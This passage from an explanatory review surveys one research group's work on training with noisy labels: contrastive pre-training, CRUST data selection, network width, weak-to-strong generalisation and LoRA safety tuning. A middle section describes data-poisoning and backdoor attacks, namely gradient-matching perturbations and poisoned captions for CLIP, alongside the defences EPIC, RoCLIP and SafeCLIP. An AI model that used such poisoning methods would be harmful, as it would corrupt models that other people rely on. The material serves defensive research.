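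Barlow Twins still pulls altered copies together, so an explanation based on the augmentation graph might extend to it. That is harder to argue for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Szczecina and colleagues trained a vision transformer on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, with 40% of the labels wrong. It scored 83.19% when trained from scratch, 92.20% after pretraining with masked autoencoding, and between 92.56% and 96.22% after pretraining with six other label-free methods. The benefit therefore extends well beyond the one contrastive loss that the proof covers.

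Supervised pre-training on other images gave mixed results. Starting from ImageNet weights, the ResNet-18 did slightly better than with SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 labels (89.43% against 88.63%), but at 80% noise its accuracy was only 33.67%. Ghosh and Lan had found the same ordering on CIFAR-100. Yet Zhu and colleagues got 82.03% at 80% noise from a linear head on frozen ImageNet features. The networks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of nearly 50 points suggests that label noise harms ImageNet features mainly when training can change them.

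Even that fragility depends on the noise. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on the Worst human labels, starting from ImageNet pretraining gave 71.88% accuracy and starting from contrastive pretraining gave 65.00%. Szczecina and colleagues found that SimCLR raised accuracy by 6 points over training from scratch (72.73% to 78.71%) when human errors again affected about 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, far less than the 30 points at 80% symmetric noise.

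The best results for frozen features in 2024 came from DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained without labels on a large outside image collection. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear head on its features and beat the previous best scores on five of the six CIFAR-N label sets, reaching 83.17% on CIFAR-100, up from 73.79%. On the sixth, the Worst set, they scored 95.71%, just behind the 96.34% of ProMix, a more elaborate method. These results support freezing good features, but they can't show that contrastive learning produced the robustness, because DINOv2's loss isn't contrastive in SimCLR's sense.

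### Are the errors really in the weak directions?

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked which directions of the features a linear head uses to fit wrong labels, which none of the tests described above did. Their features came from networks trained on ImageNet's labels, not from contrastive learning. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, made 40% of the labels wrong at random, and trained linear heads on only the strongest directions, varying how many they kept.

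EfficientNet-B0, a network with 1,280 features, gained the most. A head with all the directions and a default penalty on large weights scored 49.0%. With about 60 directions it scored 85.0%, close to the 88.8% it reached with clean labels. The other two networks, each with 512 features, gained about 13 points from using fewer directions. With clean labels, dropping the weak directions gave essentially no gain, so they did harm only when there were label errors to fit.

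Wang and Zhang then measured how far apart the class averages lie along each direction. The strongest 40 directions contained at least 98.5% of this separation in all three networks. The 2022 theory describes this arrangement, but here it appeared in features from ordinary supervised training, so contrastive learning isn't needed to produce it.

Much of the improvement came from having fewer features. When Wang and Zhang projected EfficientNet's features onto random directions instead of the strongest ones, they still gained 27 of the 36 points. This is unsurprising, because the amount of label noise a linear head can fit is limited by the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 5,000 pictures, the limit is 26% for 1,280 features, 10% for 512 and about 1% for 60. The remaining 9 points came from choosing the strongest directions rather than random ones.

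Tuning the penalty worked better than removing directions. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 pictures with clean labels to choose the settings, which left 4,000 for training. EfficientNet scored 50.2% with the default penalty, 84.1% with the best number of directions, and 85.9% with all directions and a tuned penalty. The tuned penalty scored highest in all six combinations of network and noise level. This is consistent with the proof, in which the ridge filter shrinks weak directions gradually and so preserves whatever class information they contain. The results also mean that freezing the encoder isn't enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues had tuned their penalty too, using only the noisy labels.

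The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where keeping fewer directions gained 1.7 points at 40% noise and 4.6 at 80%. In the one fine-tuned network that Wang and Zhang examined, cutting directions didn't help. They tried only one training recipe at 20% noise, so this is weak evidence about the Jacobian, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about frozen features also hold for fine-tuned networks.

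Strong directions help only if they match the classes, and Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, found a case where the directions seem not to match. They trained a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 40.9% with 40% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the same family of features fell by less than one percentage point at that noise level.

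Symmetric noise is much more damaging here because some diagnoses have far more pictures than others. The full dataset has 12,875 pictures of ordinary moles and only 239 of dermatofibromas, a harmless kind of skin growth. If 40% of all labels move evenly to the other seven classes, about 143 dermatofibromas keep their label, while about 1,430 other pictures get that label by mistake. Only 9% of the pictures labelled "dermatofibroma" would then show one. In CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, 60% of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats.

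Even so, the voting argument predicts the right answer if the dermatofibromas form a compact group, because the true label would still outnumber each wrong one there by about 143 to 14. The head presumably fails because the features mix dermatofibromas with other lesions, and its 62.2% with clean labels suggests that they do. These linear-head figures are for DINOv2, though Li and Wang also tested BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained by contrasting medical images with their captions. The result doesn't contradict the low-rank explanation, because it involves neither SimCLR-style features nor a measurement of singular values. It shows that freezing a strong general-purpose encoder can't make up for features that separate the classes poorly. With a small two-layer head, ELR, a method designed for noisy labels, raised balanced accuracy at 40% symmetric noise from 45.4% to 55.6%. Zhu and colleagues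 had found that ELR made no real difference on the Worst labels of CIFAR-10, where DINOv2 features already separate the classes well.

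## How does the paper fit Mirzasoleiman's other work on robust training?

Mirzasoleiman's group studies how the training data, the network itself, and any pre-training affect a network's robustness to label noise. The contrastive learning paper covers pre-training, but the group works mostly on data. Mirzasoleiman describes the main goal as developing rigorous methods for selecting the most useful training examples. In *Data-efficient and Robust Learning from Massive Datasets*, a 2021 ICML workshop talk, Mirzasoleiman gave medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and fraud detection as areas where training on all the data is a mistake because labels are noisy and classes are very uneven.

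The group also wants its methods to come with proofs. In *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020) argue that guarantees matter most in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. They also introduced CRUST, the selection method that was combined with contrastive pre-training in the 2022 experiments.

### Choosing the data

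CRUST already relied on the idea that correct labels lie mostly along the Jacobian's strong directions and label errors mostly along its weak ones. Since there are few strong directions and very many weak ones, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues expect correctly labelled examples to have similar gradients and mislabelled ones to have scattered gradients. (An example's gradient determines how training on it would change the network.) CRUST repeats four steps during training:

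1. Group the examples by the class that the network currently predicts for them.
2. In each group, choose a set of medoids, which are examples that represent the others. The best set has the smallest total distance from each example's gradient to that of its nearest medoid.
3. Weight each medoid by the number of examples nearest to it.
4. Blend each medoid with a random example from its cluster, using mixup, and train on the blends.

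Finding the best medoids would take too long, so CRUST adds them greedily, one at a time. Mirzasoleiman had earlier developed faster versions of this greedy algorithm with Andreas Krause, who supervised Mirzasoleiman's doctorate. To save more time, CRUST compares gradients only at the last layer, where they are the predicted probabilities minus the label.

Suppose a network gives ten pictures of cats the same prediction: 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% truck. Seven are labelled "cat", two "dog" and one "truck". The last-layer gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) for a picture labelled "cat" and (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) for one labelled "dog". Pictures with the same label have the same gradient, and the gradients for any two different labels are 1.41 apart. The total distance from a picture's gradient to the other nine is therefore 4.2 if the picture is labelled "cat", 11.3 if it is labelled "dog" and 12.7 if it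 is labelled "truck", so the best single medoid is a correctly labelled picture.

If we ask for two medoids, however, the second will be a cat labelled "dog", because that reduces the total distance most, from 4.2 to 1.4. So the selection rule doesn't exclude wrong labels by itself. In this example, the weights limit the wrong label's influence. The picture labelled "truck" is equally far from both medoids and could be assigned to either, so the "cat" medoid counts seven or eight times and the "dog" medoid only two or three. This weighting is much like the vote in the 2022 proof.

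CRUST's guarantee assumes that the selected subset is almost clean. The theorem represents classes as numbers between −1 and 1, and requires the share of wrong labels in the subset to be less than an eighth of the gap between neighbouring classes. With ten classes the gap is at most 2/9, so the limit is 2.8%. CRUST usually selects half of the data, so if 80% of all labels are wrong, at least 60% of the labels in the subset are wrong too. The theorem therefore can't explain CRUST's result on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, where CRUST had its largest lead over the best competing method (58.3% to 52.3%).

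That result also proved hard to reproduce. When Xue and colleagues ran the public code for the contrastive learning paper, CRUST reached only 33.8% in the same test, and 85.3% instead of 91.1% at 20% noise. The gain from pre-training therefore depends on the baseline. CRUST after pre-training scored 77.9%, 44.1 points above the rerun but only 19.6 above the original figure.

CRUST and contrastive pre-training are both meant to keep a network from learning along weak directions. CRUST drops rows of the Jacobian, which correspond to training examples, and has to choose which ones again as the network changes. Pre-training affects every row by changing the network's starting parameters, and it doesn't use the labels. Xue and colleagues connect the two methods, arguing that shrinking the weak singular values makes the clusters of clean examples clearer and so easier for CRUST to find.

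### Choosing the network

Larger networks usually do better on new data, even when they have far more parameters than they need to fit the training set. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, who also wrote the contrastive learning paper, found an exception in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022). With enough label noise, test loss eventually rises again as a network gets wider, an effect they call the final ascent.

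Their theory deals with a simple linear network whose first layer is random and fixed, while ridge regression trains the second. Label noise adds a variance term to the test loss, and this term scales with

κ = σ²d/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. With a ridge penalty of 0.2 in the theory's units, their formula gives a noise term of 0.50κ when the hidden layer is as wide as the input, 0.74κ at twice that width and 0.96κ at ten times. The other parts of the loss eventually fall with width, so the total rises only if κ is large enough. More training data lowers κ and weakens the effect.

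Surprisingly, a stronger penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced. With no penalty, the noise term reaches κ once the hidden layer is as wide as the input, and then stays there. A penalty lowers the noise term at medium widths but hardly changes it in very wide networks.

Methods designed for noisy labels can have the same effect. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Xue and colleagues saw the final ascent at 30% asymmetric noise, but at 40% symmetric noise they saw it only when they added ELR. One remedy was to train only a random fraction of a wide network's weights. In the theory, halving that fraction is equivalent to doubling the penalty, but in real networks, training only a fraction of the weights lowered the loss further than adjusting the penalty did.

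In the contrastive learning paper, a ResNet-34 did much better than the far smaller ResNet-32 at 80% noise. The apparent conflict with the width study may come from their different settings. Both ResNets were pre-trained contrastively, while the width theory assumes random features. The width study also varied the width of a single architecture over many values and mainly tracked test loss. The contrastive learning paper compared the accuracy of two different architectures, which is too few sizes to show whether performance declines as networks grow larger still.

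Pre-training might even remove the final ascent. In the random-feature model, extra width adds directions along which the model can fit noise, whereas the 2022 theorem implies that extra contrastive features would be weak. This is only a conjecture, and testing it would require varying the width of contrastively pre-trained networks, which neither paper does in its main experiments.

### When someone corrupts the data on purpose

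Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, often to make a network misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker doesn't need to change any labels. The Gradient Matching attack alters 1% of the training pictures, each too slightly for a person to notice, so that their combined gradient resembles the gradient of the target picture with a wrong label. Training on the altered pictures then has almost the same effect as training on the mislabelled target.

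Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that only about 8% of the altered pictures did any harm when a network was trained from scratch. The gradients of these pictures became isolated from those of the rest of their class early in training. Their defence, EPIC, therefore finds medoids every few epochs and drops any that has no other example assigned to it. On CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, but test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%.

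EPIC and CRUST both find medoids in gradient space, but CRUST would keep an isolated medoid with a weight of one, while EPIC removes it. This comparison is inferred from the algorithms, as the EPIC paper doesn't cite CRUST.

Freezing the encoder, which helps against random label errors, can make poisoning easier. If only the last layer is trainable, the attacker has to imitate a gradient with far fewer entries, and Yang and colleagues found that about 90% of the altered pictures became effective. Another attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 86% of tests against a frozen encoder whose parameters the attacker knew. EPIC reduced that success rate to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

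Contrastive learning becomes vulnerable when it uses text. CLIP, a widely used model of images and language, learns by pulling each picture towards its caption and pushing it away from other captions, so a false caption can do the same damage as a wrong label. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) cite earlier evidence that poisoning 0.0001% of the pairs can be enough, which would be 400 of the 400 million pairs in CLIP's training data. The 2022 theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that partners are two altered copies of one picture, so no caption can link a deer to a truck.

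Their defence, RoCLIP, keeps a changing pool of random captions. Every few epochs, it matches each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A correctly captioned picture of a deer will usually get another deer caption, while one falsely captioned as a truck will usually get a caption that isn't about trucks, which breaks the association the attacker wanted. RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 12.5%.

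The group's later defence, SafeCLIP, cut the attack success rate to 0%. SafeCLIP begins with contrastive learning on images and captions separately, so its first stage includes the image-only training that the 2022 theorem describes.

### Learning from a weaker model

Wrong labels can also come from another model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the mistakes. Researchers use this set-up as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) investigates which of the supervisor's errors the strong model copies.

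Their answer depends on each model's principal directions, the parts of its features that a sample of data captures reliably. For each model they define a filter, P, which multiplies the component of the labels along a principal direction of strength λ by

λ / (λ + β + γ).

Here β is the ridge penalty, and γ is an extra penalty that arises from the model's remaining directions. Without γ, this is the same filter as in the 2022 proof. Write P_w for the weak model's filter, P_s for the strong model's, and y for the list of n true labels. They prove that

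gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n,

where the gap is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions after training on the weak labels and after training on the true ones. The factor I − P_w keeps whatever the weak model fails to learn about the true labels. P_s then keeps the part of this that the strong model can express along its own principal directions, and those are the errors it copies.

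In one of their examples, the true label is a random number with variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to the label, while the weak model's best feature is 60% label and 40% unrelated noise, measured by variance. The weak model has a squared error of 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from predicting values too close to zero and 0.24 from the noise. The strong model copies the first error because it can produce a shrunken label by scaling down its own feature. It has no principal direction that matches the noise, so it doesn't copy the second error, and its squared error on new examples is 0.16.

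The strong model still fits the weak labels almost perfectly on the training examples, including the noise. It does this through its many other directions, which have almost no effect on new examples, so the memorisation is harmless. In the 2022 theory, weak directions instead help by making wrong labels hard to memorise. The 2025 paper doesn't cite the earlier one, so the connection between them is again an inference.

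Xue and colleagues tested their account on molecular prediction and five language tasks, the latter with 52 language models in total.

| Tasks | Strong model | Weak models | What the training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear head |
| Two tests of moral judgement | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Linear head |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole network |

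For each pair of models, they estimated the largest gap that any labels of a given size could produce. The estimate requires no true labels, and it correlated strongly with the strong model's error in all three settings, including full fine-tuning, which the theorem doesn't cover. Among the smaller language models, it was a much better guide than model size. The estimate depends on two values that the researcher has to choose. Each experiment also kept the strong model fixed, so the results are mainly about comparing supervisors.

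Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, build on this account and show why a label-free estimate can't always identify the best supervisor. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the large errors lie in directions the student can represent. They also construct two situations with identical unlabelled evidence but different best supervisors, so some correct labels are needed to tell them apart.

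Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) use low rank in a different sense in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. During safety training, they restricted the changes to a reasoning model's weights to low-rank matrices, which doesn't require the model's features to be low-rank. They found that rank one was enough for the best balance between safety and reasoning ability.
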